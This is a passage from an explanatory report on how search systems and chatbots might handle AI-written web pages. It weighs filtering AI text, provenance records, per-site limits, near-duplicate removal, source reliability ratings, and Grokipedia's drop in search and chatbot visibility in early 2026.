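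These figures show what removing all the AI-written pages would do to a full pool of 10 originals and 20 additions:

| Pages added | Correct pages in the full pool (%) | Correct pages after removing AI text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 61.8 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial | 42.9 | 51.7 |

The same filter would lower the share of correct pages in one case and raise it in the other. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results, as quoted in SISTRIX's *Google vs. AI Content*, also say that generative tools can produce both high-quality and low-quality pages.

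Knowing who wrote a page is more useful for judging how much support an answer has, since pages that a model wrote from the same sources are not independent. A system could still use one of these pages as a clear summary and look to the original sources for evidence.

### Records of origin, site limits and reliability rankings

Records of where a page came from could provide this information without a detector. Yu, Kim and Kim propose that search engines build "provenance graphs" before adding pages to the index, to help flag fluent pages that attribute few of their claims. They did not test the idea. A record of authorship would be easy to keep for Grokipedia, which openly presents its text as AI-written, but an anonymous content farm has little reason to supply one. A page with many attributions can also cite poor sources, as Grokipedia does.

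Limiting the number of pages from each site would exclude few AI-written pages. In the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the 25 sites that chatbots cited most often accounted for 23.8 per cent of all citations but only 2.9 per cent of the AI-written pages. Most sites received only one citation, so a limit per site wouldn't affect them. Removing near-copies from different sites is more promising, although the tests by Metales and colleagues showed that rewriting can defeat ordinary similarity checks. Druck and Smith note that a lack of variety sometimes reflects real agreement, which a system could mistake for copying.

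Reliability rankings judge sources by their record instead of their authorship. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses fact-checking databases and media credibility ratings to measure how much chatbots' answers rely on credible sources. A search system could use similar ratings to order its results. But many of the little-known sites that chatbots cite only once probably have no ratings, and a good rating for a site doesn't guarantee that a particular page is right.

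When Grokipedia lost visibility in Google in late January and early February 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI features also cited it less often, according to Peec AI, a company that tracks visibility in AI search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall across these services. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the chatbots depend on Google's ranking, in which case a decision about one site can spread quickly. Demoting a site limits the reach of its errors without anyone having to find each one, but it also hides the site's accurate pages, and a mistaken promotion could spread just as widely.
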